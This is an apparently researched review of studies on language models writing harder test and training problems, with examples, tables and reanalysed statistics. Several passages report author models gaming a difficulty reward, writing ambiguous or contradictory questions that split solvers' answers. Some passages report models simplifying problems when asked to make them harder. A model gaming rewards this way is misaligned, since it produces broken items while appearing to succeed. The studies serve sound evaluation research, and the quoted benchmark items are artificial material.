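|---|---|---|
| Missing definitions or information | 8,630 | 22% |
| Conflicting conditions or logic | 8,142 | 21% |
| Too much computation | 1,948 | 5% |
| Missing implementation details | 1,926 | 5% |
| Other unsolvable questions | 5,476 | 14% |
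| Question became easier | 12,916 | 33% |

In a third of the failures, the model made the question easier instead of harder. It simplified the constraints, used smaller numbers or removed an important condition. Nearly two thirds of the unsolvable questions lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. These counts depend on automatic checks, which sometimes rejected good questions.

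Over the eight rounds, the share of solvable questions stayed high for GLM-4.6 but collapsed for smaller models under the demanding prompt. Peng and colleagues conclude that the smaller models were writing questions too complex for them to reason about. They avoided the collapse in Qwen3-8B by training it on cases where it had written several acceptable versions and then failed. After this training, it averaged 58.5 in the comparison with the check, higher than the untrained Qwen3-32B.

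Repeated rewriting doesn't always make questions worse. *DéjàQ* (2026) simulated 100 rounds of changes to a collection of problems while keeping the model fixed. Problems that had been changed more times weren't significantly more likely to be invalid, although training the model did affect validity. The system selected problems for their value in training and didn't require each version to be harder than the last. Requiring each version to be harder may therefore harm questions more than the number of rewrites does.

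### Five kinds of fault

Some faults leave an item valid but tedious, while others leave it without a definite answer or with the wrong answer key.

The mildest fault is a longer calculation. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists changing a number, for example from an integer to a fraction, as a poor way to make a problem harder. The arithmetic becomes more tedious, but the steps stay the same. Shah and colleagues give an extreme example, a question that asks for the sum of the first 100 terms of a series arranged in sections. They describe it as tedious but technically not wrong. Its more serious flaw is that the fourth section is supposed to contain numbers divisible by 4 but not by 2, and no such numbers exist.

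A model can also add more conditions to an item. Peng and colleagues show this with a programming problem that asks how many selections from a list of numbers have an odd sum. A program can solve it in one pass through the list by keeping two running counts, one for odd sums and one for even sums. The first rewrite also required an even number of elements and a sum that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, which raised the number of counts to 12. The second rewrite had five conditions and needed 120 counts, but the difficulty rating didn't change. The third set conditions on the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and when the number of elements is divided by 8, so it needed 2,310 × 8 = 18,480 counts.

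The method is the same in every version, so a solver who understands the first can write a program for the last. But Peng and colleagues class the last version as unsolvable, partly because a list of 100,000 numbers would take about 1.8 billion operations, more than programming contests usually allow, and partly because so few selections meet the conditions that the answer is almost always zero. The second reason holds only for short lists. The expected number of qualifying selections is less than one among 14 numbers, but about 58,000 among 30. The question still has a definite answer, and its main fault is the amount of computation it requires.

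A question whose conditions contradict each other has no answer. One question in Shah and colleagues' study describes a rectangle with an area of 360. One side must be a term of the sequence 5, 12, 19, …, and the other a term of 10, 13, 16, …. The only terms of the first sequence that divide 360 are 5, 12, 40 and 180, so the other side would have to be 72, 30, 9 or 2, none of which is in the second sequence.

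Other questions leave out something the solver needs. One asks for the height of a streetlight whose beam just reaches the ends of two sloping paths, but doesn't fully specify how the paths lie relative to the light. The solver has to guess the layout, and different guesses can give different answers.

A wrong answer key can make an easy item look like one that nobody can solve. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the solver must find the angles θ for which x = sin θ satisfies x⁴ − x² − 12 = 0. The only real solutions for x are 2 and −2, but a sine always lies between −1 and 1, so no such angles exist. The model reached this point, then replaced 2 and −2 with the nearest possible values, 1 and −1, and solved for θ. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* found that flawed reference answers affected only a small fraction of questions but had a very large effect on their measured difficulty.

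### The verifier's own ceiling

A solvability check can remove many of these faults, but only those the verifier recognizes. Peng and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the verifier, and three experts with PhDs reviewed 200 of the questions it had accepted or rejected (300 according to an appendix). They found that 82% of the accepted questions were sound and that 90% of the rejections were correct.

At the failure rates in the earlier invented example, the 18% of accepted questions that were broken would account for about 78% of a strong solver's failures.

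The other 10% of rejected questions matter just as much for the claims about rarity and impossibility. They were logically sound, but the verifier labeled them unsolvable because it couldn't solve them. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox". If the same error rate applied to all 26,122 questions rejected as unsolvable, about 2,600 of them would have been sound.

A model that verifies test items tends to remove valid ones that are above its own ability. If it also wrote the items, it tends to remove the ones that would show it can write beyond its competence. The remaining items will then look easy for the model, even if some of the originals weren't.

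### Rewrites tested on solvers

The best evidence that models can make items harder comes from studies that tested the rewritten items on solvers. In *Code2Math*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 mathematics problems to rewrite and let them run code to explore patterns and look for counterexamples. Each model had up to 20 attempts per problem. A second agent checked the proposed solution for errors, and a third rated the change on a five-point scale. A rewrite passed only if it made the key idea harder to find. One that only added tedious calculation scored 2 and failed.

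GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, acting as an outside judge, approved most of the accepted problems. Approvals ranged from 74 of 90 for the model with the lowest approval rate to all 98 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's rewrites lowered one solver's success rate from 48% to 8%. GPT-5.2 at high effort was also the strongest solver, and its success rate fell much less, from 70% to between 61% and 70%, depending on which model rewrote the problems. Its drop may be smaller partly because it was also the judge, and a judge may reject problems it can't solve.

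The order in which a model writes the parts of an item also matters. *BenchEvolver* (2026) makes programming problems harder by having a model change the solution first. The model alters a working program so that the old method is no longer enough, then writes a question and tests to match. The expected outputs come from running the new program. The system keeps an item only if it passes several checks and a panel of solvers does worse on it than on the original.

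When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the problems, this method produced at least one accepted problem from 45 of 65 starting problems, compared with 29 when the model wrote the question first. Claude Opus 4.7 later judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid with the full method and 79.3% with the question-first method. The order probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the full method also gave the model a record of earlier successes and failures. Without this record, 86.2% of the problems were judged valid.

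Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* by keeping the correct answer fixed. They started with 24 standard programming problems, including coloring a graph and scheduling jobs, each with a reference program that people had checked. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the problem statements for up to ten rounds to make a panel of four models fail. After each rewrite, the reference program had to produce the stated output for every example, and a model outside the panel had to solve the new version.

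Half of the problems have known efficient solutions, and the rest are NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for solving every case. Twelve other models attempted the original statements and the final rewrites. On the rewrites, their average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% for the problems with efficient solutions and from 61.4% to 41.9% for the NP-complete problems. Annotators found that only 20 of 480 sampled rewrites (4.2%) had changed the task or introduced an error, so faulty rewrites can't explain most of the drop.

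The underlying problems stayed the same, however. Gemini removed familiar wording, placed the tasks in new settings and described the constraints less directly. On the NP-complete problems, crashes were the most common failure. Across both groups, 27% of crashes came from misreading the input format, and nearly half came from malformed or truncated code. The rewrites therefore show that a model can make a problem harder to recognize and read while keeping it valid, but not that it can devise one that needs a harder algorithm.

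## Training runs that reward authors for difficulty

Unlike prompting for harder items, training changes the author model itself. In reinforcement learning, the author writes many items, a formula gives each one a score called the reward, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of item that scored well. If models write easy items out of habit, rewarding difficulty should lead them to write harder ones. But a training run goes through thousands of items, too many for people to check, so it needs an automatic measure of difficulty, and the usual measures also rate broken items as difficult.

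Most of these runs are meant to produce training problems rather than tests. Many use self-play, in which one model or two copies of it write problems and learn to solve them.

### The R-Zero loop

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) starts with two copies of one small model and no outside problems or answers. One copy becomes the author and the other the solver. The author's prompt calls for a new mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

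The solver attempts each problem ten times. Its most common answer becomes the key, and p is the share of the ten answers that match it. The author's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten do. Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for problems that share much of their wording with others in the same batch.

After a few steps of training, the author writes 8,000 problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and an agreement filter keeps the problems on which three to seven of the answers match each other. The solver then trains on these problems, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the key. Then a new round begins with the updated solver.

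The solver learns by comparing its better attempts at a problem with its worse ones, so it learns nothing from a problem it always or never gets right. If p is the solver's chance of getting a problem right, the variance among its attempts is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The same expression gives the information in a test answer under the Rasch model. Since the author and solver start as the same model, the author in effect earns reward for writing problems at the limit of its own ability.

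But p measures agreement, not correctness. If seven of the ten solutions reach the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the key. Huang and colleagues checked how often the keys were right, once with GPT-4o as the judge and once with Gemini. They also tested whether the questions became harder by having the solver from the end of round one answer questions from later rounds. The last column gives the current solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 42.6.

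| Round | Correct keys, judged by GPT-4o | Correct keys, judged by Gemini | Score of the round-one solver | Benchmark average of the current solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 59.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 47.0% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | – | 46.5 |

The judges disagree about how good the answer keys were, but both found that the keys got worse every round. Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder, which made the solver's vote less reliable.

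The evidence that the questions got harder is weaker than the table suggests. The untrained model scored 48.0%, 52.5% and 44.0% on the questions from the first three rounds, which is not a steady fall. With 200 questions per round, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The researchers also treated GPT-4o's answer as correct for every question, including any that had no correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver matches GPT-4o on 70% of valid questions and 20% of invalid ones. If the valid share falls from 76.5% to 52.5%, the solver's score falls from about 58% to 46%, even though the valid questions are no harder than before.

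Huang and colleagues expected very low agreement to be a common sign of an ambiguous or ill-posed question, so that the filter would also act as quality control. When they removed the filter, the solver's average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning tests. But the filter also removes questions that are too easy to teach anything, so this drop doesn't show that it removed the invalid ones.

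### What the agreement filter keeps

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, tested this directly in *Questioning the Questions*. They ran R-Zero on a model with 4 billion parameters, took 200 questions from each round before filtering, and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed the filter were valid, so filtering lowered the valid share further.

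These two figures give the rate at which the filter kept valid questions relative to invalid ones. Filtering multiplies the odds that a question is valid by exactly this ratio:

(27.64 / 72.36) ÷ (39.5 / 60.5) ≈ 0.382 ÷ 0.653 ≈ 0.585

The filter therefore kept valid questions at roughly 0.6 times the rate of invalid ones. The percentages are consistent with 123 of the 200 questions passing, 34 of them valid. In that case, the filter kept 43% of the valid questions and 74% of the invalid ones.

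Disagreement has this effect because a solver's answers can split for two reasons. The question may be close to the limit of the solver's ability, so that it is right on only some attempts, or the question may allow several answers. Suppose the author asks how many ways four people can sit around a table. The answer is 6 if rotations count as the same seating and 24 if they count separately. Both calculations are trivial, but if the solver's ten attempts divide evenly between the two answers, the author earns the full reward.

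A contradictory question can split the answers in the same way, because the answer depends on which condition the solver ignores. Li and colleagues sorted 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets by fault. Of these, 29% were contradictory, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% were missing information.

A valid question passes the filter only if its difficulty is within a fairly narrow range. If it is too easy, nearly all the answers agree, and if it is too hard, the wrong answers often vary so much that fewer than three match. An ambiguous question can pass at any level of difficulty.

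The reward for the author uses the same signal as the filter. An author that writes an ambiguous question gets the same reward as one that writes a hard question, so it becomes more likely to write more ambiguous ones. This would explain why the share of valid questions also fell before filtering, although Li and colleagues didn't test the reward and the filter separately.

### Repaired questions and repeated ones

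Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm the solver by training the same 4-billion-parameter model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first version. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, keeping each question in the same field of mathematics and changing its difficulty as little as possible.

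The untrained model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the repaired set raised the average to 49.91. Training on the original set, in which two fifths of the questions were invalid, raised it only to 46.54, about a tenth of the gain. Some of the difference could come from other improvements that a much stronger model made while repairing the questions, but the test is still good evidence that invalid questions made training less effective.

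R-Zero's question-writing models also began to repeat themselves. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from round five, the three most common types of problem made up 59.5%. In a separate count, the share of the five largest types rose from 17% in round one to 69% in round five. The penalty for repetition missed much of this because it compares wording. It split the largest type into 22 groups, and since the penalty depends on group size, each question received only a small one. A model that finds one kind of problem on which the solver's answers disagree can therefore keep writing it with new numbers and phrasing.

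Wrong keys alone don't explain why these runs eventually fail. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after round one, when about 71% of its keys were correct, while a 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round three, when 49% were correct. They suggest that models lose variety when they train only on their own output, which fits the repetition that Li and colleagues later measured.

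### Checking validity before rewarding difficulty

The obvious remedy is to count a solver's failures only after checking that the question is sound. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds a verifier to self-play for this purpose. The author submits a problem with an answer, and the solver's failures raise the author's reward only if the verifier accepts both. According to Li and colleagues, the verifier for general mathematics problems was GPT-5.4, so the method needs a model much stronger than the one in training.

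Li and colleagues wanted the solver itself to identify invalid questions. Their method, R-Quest, first trains the solver on about 1,900 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labeled valid or invalid. The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer or for rejecting an invalid question, loses half a point for rejecting a valid one, and otherwise earns nothing.

Self-play then begins, and the solver checks each new question nine times. If it rejects the question more than half the time, the author receives a negative reward. If the question passes, a copy of the original model compares it with eight others from the same batch, and the author earns nothing if any of them is the same type of problem. Only a question that passes both checks can earn the author a reward for making the solver's answers disagree.

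A type that makes up a share q of the batch has about a (1 − q)^8 chance of passing the second check. This is 43% when the share is 10%, and 6% when it is 30%. Raising the number of comparisons to sixteen reduced repetition further but lowered mathematics scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

The two methods diverged widely over ten rounds.

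| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best mathematics average | 49.10 (round three) | 51.92 (round ten) |
| Mathematics average in round ten | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions in round one | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round ten | 49.0% | between 94.5% and 97.5% |
| Correct keys among valid questions, round ten | 2.06% | 54.69% |

R-Zero's solver ended more than 11 points below the untrained model. When Li and colleagues removed the validity check from R-Quest, performance also collapsed in the later rounds. Removing the repetition check caused a milder decline.

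Nearly all of R-Quest's questions were valid, but nearly half of the valid ones had a wrong or missing answer key. The solver's most common answer was wrong on many of these questions, which suggests that many were too hard for it. The author started from the same base model, so small models may be able to write valid questions beyond their own competence. The evidence is limited, because the solver and the author were trained separately and Li and colleagues don't report how well the author could answer its own questions.

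The solver also rejected many valid questions. On 297 questions that it had not trained on, the round-ten solver rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones and averaged 72.9% accuracy over the two classes, which implies that it accepted only 59.5% of the valid ones. These figures come from one response per question, and the vote over nine may do better. But losing reward whenever the solver wrongly rejects a question discourages the author from writing questions of that kind, and these may well include some of the hardest, as with the sound questions that Peng and colleagues' verifier couldn't solve.

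### Keys that come from running code

Another way to avoid the problem is to write tasks whose answers a computer can produce. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves programming tasks. In a deductive task, the author writes a program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output without running the program. A computer runs the program to get the answer key. As long as the program always gives the same output, the task is valid and its key is correct, however badly the solver does.

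To study how the difficulty of these tasks changed, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 800 deductive tasks from different points in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They collected eight responses to each task from both the trained model and the original one. Tasks from later in training had lower solve rates, so difficulty rose while validity held. The solve rates support the claim about difficulty because the answer key did not depend on the solver's votes.

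The later tasks also drew longer responses, so some of their extra difficulty may come from having more program steps to trace rather than from ideas that are harder to find. Something similar may have happened in Peng and colleagues' study, where the authors kept adding conditions to programming problems.

Absolute Zero normally sets the author's reward to one minus the solve rate, with no reward if the solver always or never succeeds. When Chae and colleagues replaced this with R-Zero's formula, which peaks at a solve rate of 50%, final accuracy fell by 2%. Targeting a 50% solve rate evidently isn't essential to training a useful author, and they think R-Zero's gains came from other parts of its design.

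### Questions built from existing problems

*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the solver's vote but gave the author an existing problem to work from. In each round, it selected mathematics problems that the current solver answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. The author saw one of these problems with its solution and wrote a new one. The author earned the full reward if agreement among the solver's answers to the new problem fell within a target range. The solver's majority answer became the answer key, and GPT-5.2 checked it before the solver trained on the problem.

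To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each new question 32 times. A score of 70 means 70% of the attempts failed. The acceptance rate is the share of questions on which the final solver's majority answer matched GPT-5.2's.

| Author | Difficulty, 4B model | Acceptance, 4B model | Difficulty, 8B model | Acceptance, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 33.7% | – | 36.1% |
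| Round 1 | 58.1 | 64.5% | 45.7 | 65.7% |
| Round 2 | 70.7 | 70.8% | 64.4 | 72.1% |
| Round 3 | 73.9 | 76.5% | 70.7 | 75.3% |

Here difficulty and acceptance rose together. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of validity, since two models can agree on the same reading of an ambiguous question, or disagree about a sound one because the weaker model made a mistake. But the same final solver answered the questions from every round, so the rise in acceptance doesn't come from an improving solver. Harder questions should also have lowered acceptance by causing more mistakes. The most natural explanation is that the questions became sounder as they became harder.

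The existing problems account for part of the result. Each author model worked from a problem with a known difficulty and an attached solution, and the selected problems became harder as the solver improved. An untrained model gained less from such examples, and it produced usable questions less often as the examples became harder.

In D2Evo, the author and solver are successive versions of one model. The untrained 4B model failed 74% of its attempts at the round-three questions, but the fully trained solver's majority answer over ten attempts matched GPT-5.2's answer on 76.5% of them. The questions were therefore hard for the model before training, but most seem to have been within the trained model's ability. This fits the average claim, although a majority vote is more reliable than a single attempt.

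In D2Evo, Zhang and colleagues found that using separate models to write and solve questions, rather than one shared model, lowered the average mathematics score by 1.4 points for the 4B model and 2.2 points for the 8B model. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in R-Zero, where only 32.6% of answer keys were correct by round three with a shared model, compared with 48.8% with separate models. The results may differ because GPT-5.2 caught many of the wrong keys in D2Evo before the shared model could train on them.

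In *Learning to Pose Problems*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also give the author an existing problem, but ask it to make hard problems easier and easy ones harder. If a is the solver's agreement on the existing problem and b its agreement on the new one, the main part of the reward is

1 − |b − (1 − a)| + min(b, 1 − b)

The first part is largest when the new problem is as hard as the old one was easy, and the last term is largest when half of the answers agree. If a is 0.9, the reward is 1.1 whether b is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. An author can therefore earn the maximum by making an easy problem only hard enough that half of the answers agree.

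During training, more of the new problems crossed the 50% line in the intended direction, but the average size of the change in difficulty fell. So the author became better at controlling difficulty, without a general rise in difficulty. In one example, the solver was right half the time when asked to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The author replaced this with a problem about counting the arrangements of PAIRED in which E and D are not adjacent, a valid question whose answer is 480.

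Wei and colleagues removed unsolvable questions after the author model had finished training, when OpenAI's o3-mini supplied the answer keys, but they don't report a separate validity rate. They justify using agreement as a stand-in for accuracy by reporting a correlation of 0.89 between the two on the human-written MATH problems, nearly all of which should have a definite answer. The correlation may not hold for questions a model writes, because disagreement on those may come from the question itself.

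### Choosing the most disputed problem

*QueST* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selects for more disagreement between solutions than R-Zero does. GPT-4o writes several solutions to a programming problem, along with test inputs, and the researchers run every solution on every input. The difficulty score is one minus the share of solutions that give the most common output, averaged over the inputs. If six of eight solutions agree on every input, the score is 0.25. The author model writes eight problems from each prompt, and the researchers train it on the one with the highest score.

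Before training the author, they tested whether this score picks out useful problems. They used different methods to choose sets of 3,000 from 50,000 generated problems, then trained a small model on solutions to each set.

| How the 3,000 problems were chosen | Score on LiveCodeBench | Average length of solutions, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement | 39.3 | 14,200 |
| Longest solutions | 38.4 | 22,600 |
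| Middling disagreement | 36.4 | 14,100 |
| At random | 36.3 | 11,900 |
| Least disagreement | 32.4 | 6,800 |

The most disputed problems were the best training material, ahead of problems chosen for long solutions, which took far more computing. Hu and colleagues also report that the model they trained to write problems produces challenging ones that are more useful for training than GPT-4o's.

None of this shows that the problems were valid. A vague specification leads programmers to write programs that behave differently, so a rule that always picks the most disputed of eight problems should favor vague ones even more than a rule that aims for the midpoint. Hu and colleagues drop a problem if more than half of the test outputs are missing because the programs failed to run, but a program can run and still implement a different reading of the question. The benchmark gain doesn't show that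 the problems were valid either, because a student model can learn useful techniques from a stronger model's worked solutions to a flawed problem, even though that problem would be useless in a test.

### From small models to frontier test writers

The authors in these runs had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and most were base models with little prior training in following instructions, so their rates of invalid questions are weak evidence about frontier models. Almost a quarter of R-Zero's questions were already invalid in round one, whereas the verifier in MathDuels excluded only 2% of the problems that much stronger models wrote. R-Zero's collapse into a few problem types also required repeated training on the author's own successes, and prompting a finished model for a test involves no such training.

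The filter's effect is more general because it doesn't depend on training the author. A test builder who generates items with a frontier model and keeps those on which solvers disagree applies the same kind of selection. If the ratio of 0.585 carried over, filtering would raise the share of broken items in a set from 2% to about 3.4%, or from 23% to about 34%.

The ratio could be much worse for strong solvers. They answer most model-written items consistently, so the filter would discard most of the valid items but keep ambiguous ones, which would still get mixed answers. The ratio could also be better if strong solvers agree on the most sensible reading of a badly worded question. The solvers in the training runs were too weak to show which effect is larger.

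Research on small models has the advantage that a far stronger model can check their work. With some authority, GPT-5.6-Sol could judge R-Quest's questions and GPT-5.2 could check D2Evo's answer keys. No stronger model exists to check natural-language questions written by frontier models, and only code execution or a formal proof gives the same assurance.

Absolute Zero and D2Evo show that training can change how difficult an author's items usually are. With a reliable check on the answer key, small models learned to write harder items without an apparent loss of validity. Pratt and colleagues' small author also got better at targeting its questions after training. Larger models could probably learn the same thing, but these runs don't show how much harder their items could become, or whether the items would be too hard for the models themselves to solve.

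## Valid items that their authors could not solve

One valid item that a model wrote but repeatedly fails to solve would refute the claim that models cannot write items above their own ability. Several groups have reported such items. Most of the models had help, such as an existing problem to alter or a document to read, so the results are better evidence about whether a model can exceed its ability than about how often it does so without help.

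### Altered programming problems

In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model write programming contest problems, in which a contestant's program must give the right output for hidden test inputs within a time limit. Eight experienced problem setters told the researchers that they often start from an existing problem, so the model did too. It took a random Codeforces problem with a difficulty rating below 2,200 and added, removed or changed some of its conditions.

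The model also wrote two programs to solve each new problem. One had to be fast enough for the time limit, and it served as the reference solution. The other used brute force, which means trying every possibility. Brute force is too slow for large inputs, but it is simple and therefore seldom wrong. The system ran both programs on the same inputs, including a thorough set of small ones, and rejected the problem if their answers conflicted. (It excused the brute-force program when it ran out of time.)

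This comparison removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. Out of 100 problems, then, 86 start with a correct reference solution. The comparison leaves 73 problems, and 94% of 73 is about 69. It has therefore removed about 10 problems with a wrong reference solution and 17 with a correct one. A correct fast program can fail the comparison if the brute-force program is wrong, for example, and a wrong one can pass if both programs share the same misreading. (The paper's wording could also mean that the comparison removed 27% of the faulty problems only, but that would have raised the share to just 89%.)

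Zhou and colleagues report that about 4.2% of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them, by which they mean that the problem was sound but its reference solution was wrong.

That figure is smaller than the 6% of reference solutions that were still wrong after the comparison, so it matters whether an automatic check or experts judged these problems solvable. If it was an automatic check, an error rate of a few percent could account for all of them. If it was experts, the two figures could be consistent, with about 70% of the remaining wrong solutions belonging to sound problems.

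Experts probably checked the 4.2%, but the paper isn't entirely clear. Under its grading rules, top competitive programmers judge separately whether a problem can be solved within the limits and whether the main idea of the reference solution is right. Small coding errors don't count, so a failing grade means a flaw in the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also say that experts must laboriously check problems by hand to find sound ones with wrong reference solutions. However, a caption attributes the two lowest grades, which cover the same two judgments, to automatic checks.

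### The restaurant problem

Zhou and colleagues print one of these problems in full. A city's roads form a tree, meaning there is exactly one route between any two junctions. Two restaurant chains want to open branches at the junctions. Each junction can hold at most one restaurant, and each chain must open at least one. In the original problem, neighboring junctions could not hold different chains. The model added a rule that two junctions with a common neighbor cannot hold the same chain. The task is to find the largest possible total number of restaurants and list every split between the chains that reaches it.

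Under the two rules, a restaurant can have at most one restaurant next to it. Any restaurants next to a red one must also be red, but two of them would share a neighbor and so could not both be red. An empty junction can have at most one red and one blue restaurant next to it.

The model's first sample input is five junctions in a row. The model's answer is three restaurants, either one red and two blue or two red and one blue. But four fit, because the arrangement red, red, empty, blue, blue obeys both rules. Five can't fit, because they would all have to be the same color. With four, the empty junction has to be in the middle, since otherwise at least three restaurants of one color would be in a row. The correct answer is therefore four restaurants, and the only possible split is two red and two blue.

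A brute-force program would catch this mistake at once. Each of the five junctions can be red, blue or empty, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 arrangements to try.

The rules are sound. Every tree has a finite number of arrangements, so the largest total and its splits always have definite values. A program can work inwards from the ends of the tree and record, for each number of red restaurants, the most blue ones that fit. With at most 2,000 junctions, this takes about 2,000² (4 million) steps times a modest constant, which is feasible in the two seconds allowed. However, the problem statement gives the wrong answer as a sample, so a correct program would seem to fail. The problem needs that one correction before anyone can use it.

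This example is weak evidence that the problem was above the model's ability. A person can solve the five-junction case by hand, so the wrong sample may be a slip, like the wrong keys in MathDuels. The relevant measure is how often fresh copies of the model could write a correct program for the whole problem, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. The example also casts some doubt on the 4.2%, because whoever classed the problem as solvable either missed the wrong sample or ignored it.

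The problems that the model solved only some of the time may be better evidence. For about 5% of the generated problems, the model succeeded in 10% to 50% of its attempts. A valid problem that its author usually fails is above the author's ability, even if the author sometimes solves it. The occasional successes suggest that these problems are valid, since a separately written program gave the expected outputs. If the 4.2% and the 5% don't overlap, about 9% of the problems were above the model's ability.

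### Harder problems from familiar parts

On average, the new problems were 334 rating points harder than the ones they came from. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings, so a contestant with a 50% chance of solving the original would have about a 13% chance of solving a problem 334 points harder. Problems judged novel were 498 points harder on average, and the others were 108 points harder.

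These gains measure difficulty relative to the original problem, not to the author's ability. An easy problem that gains 334 points can still be easy, and Zhou and colleagues found that problems made from very easy originals usually stayed too easy to be good. The hardest originals gained very little because the model had trouble finding changes that made them harder. This is consistent with the model being near a limit, but a hard problem may also leave less room for improvement.

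Most of the new problems combined known algorithms or put them in a familiar setting. They tended to require specialized knowledge or complicated programming more often than a clever observation. One problem that the paper presents as good enough for a competition starts with a grid of 0s and 1s. The solver picks a rectangle of a given size and may flip all the digits in any of its rows or columns. The goal is to make a border of 1s around an interior of 0s in as few flips as possible. The corners can be either digit.

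Trying every combination of flips would take far too long. But a flip changes either two digits or none in any two-by-two block, so the number of 1s in the block stays odd or stays even. A program can therefore rule out most rectangles without trying any flips. Checking for something that never changes is a standard technique in flipping puzzles, and the model's contribution was to combine it with a search for a pattern in a grid.

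A problem that recombines known techniques can still be too hard for the model that wrote it, since a model can use two techniques separately and still fail to use them together. But recombination suggests that the difficulty rarely came from a new idea.

### Hiding the steps of a solution

Patel and colleagues argued that a model can always solve a problem if it also supplies the solution. To avoid this, they proposed CHASE, a method that starts with a simple problem whose answer is known and builds a harder one around it.

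In the arithmetic version, GPT-4o-mini takes a word problem from an existing test and writes a continuation that relies on the answer without stating it. If the original answer is that Jack has 4 pens, the continuation might say that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack. The new answer is 12, but the solver first has to work out how many pens Jack has. Two other models check each new step before GPT-4o-mini adds the next. The finished problems average 3.5 steps and 255 words. A solver has to get every step right, while GPT-4o-mini works on only one short step at a time when writing the problem.

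In one example, Harry sleeps for 9 hours and his friend James for two thirds as long, which is 6 hours. They jog for four times the difference, or 12 hours, in four 3-hour sessions. They then lengthen each session by an hour but keep the same total, leaving three sessions, and later double the number to six. Finally, they add one rest session "for every 1/3 of the number of jogging sessions", and the question is how many jogging sessions they have finished after four rests. A third of six is two, so the answer is 4 × 2 = 8. Gemini 1.5 Pro got every step right until the last, where it used three jogging sessions per rest and answered 12. The arithmetic is at primary-school level, and the odd wording of the last step probably caused the error.

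The other two versions hide the solution in a long text. In the programming version, GPT-4o-mini sees ten short functions and writes a larger one that uses at least four of them. To write the larger function from a description, the solver must first find the relevant short functions among about 100 others. In the document version, GPT-4o writes a question and a multi-part answer, then spreads the parts over several documents and adds other documents on similar topics.

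Patel and colleagues made the sets harder by discarding many of the questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly. The published scores therefore understate how well the models did on all the questions they wrote. For two of the sets, the paper gives enough information to estimate the question-writing model's score before any questions were discarded.

| Set | Author | Author's score on the published set | Estimated score before discarding |
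|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 79–89% |
| Programming | GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 31% |
| Documents | GPT-4o | 55.3% | – |

GPT-4o-mini could solve most of the arithmetic problems it wrote, by either of two estimates. It wrote about 1,500 problems, and the researchers discarded roughly three quarters of those it solved, which left 500. If it solved S problems and failed F, then S + F = 1,500 and S/4 + F = 500, so S ≈ 1,333, or 89%. The second estimate uses the published score on the final set, in which GPT-4o-mini solved 242 problems and failed 258. If those 242 are a quarter of the problems it originally solved, it solved 968 out of 1,226, or 79%. The estimates differ because the paper's numbers are rounded and a model's answers vary between attempts.

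In the programming set, the researchers started with 590 problems and discarded about half of those GPT-4o-mini solved, leaving 500. They discarded 90, so GPT-4o-mini had solved about 180 of the 590, or 31%. Its published score on the remaining 500 is consistent with this: 18.8% is 94 problems, close to the expected 90. GPT-4o-mini therefore failed more than two thirds of its own problems even before any were discarded. This goes against the average claim, at least when the author has this much help.

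The programming problems were probably hard because the solver had to search for the relevant functions. Patel and colleagues accepted a description only if another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could write the function from the description and the relevant short functions alone. A fairly small model could therefore solve every accepted problem when it didn't have to search. A test of long documents needs this kind of difficulty, but the result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini can invent a programming task that is too hard for it even without the search.

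Faulty items explain only some of the failures. Patel and colleagues reviewed 100 items from each set and found errors in 7 arithmetic problems, 3 programming problems and 6 document questions. Even if GPT-4o-mini failed all 7 faulty arithmetic problems in every 100, it would still have failed about 45 valid ones.

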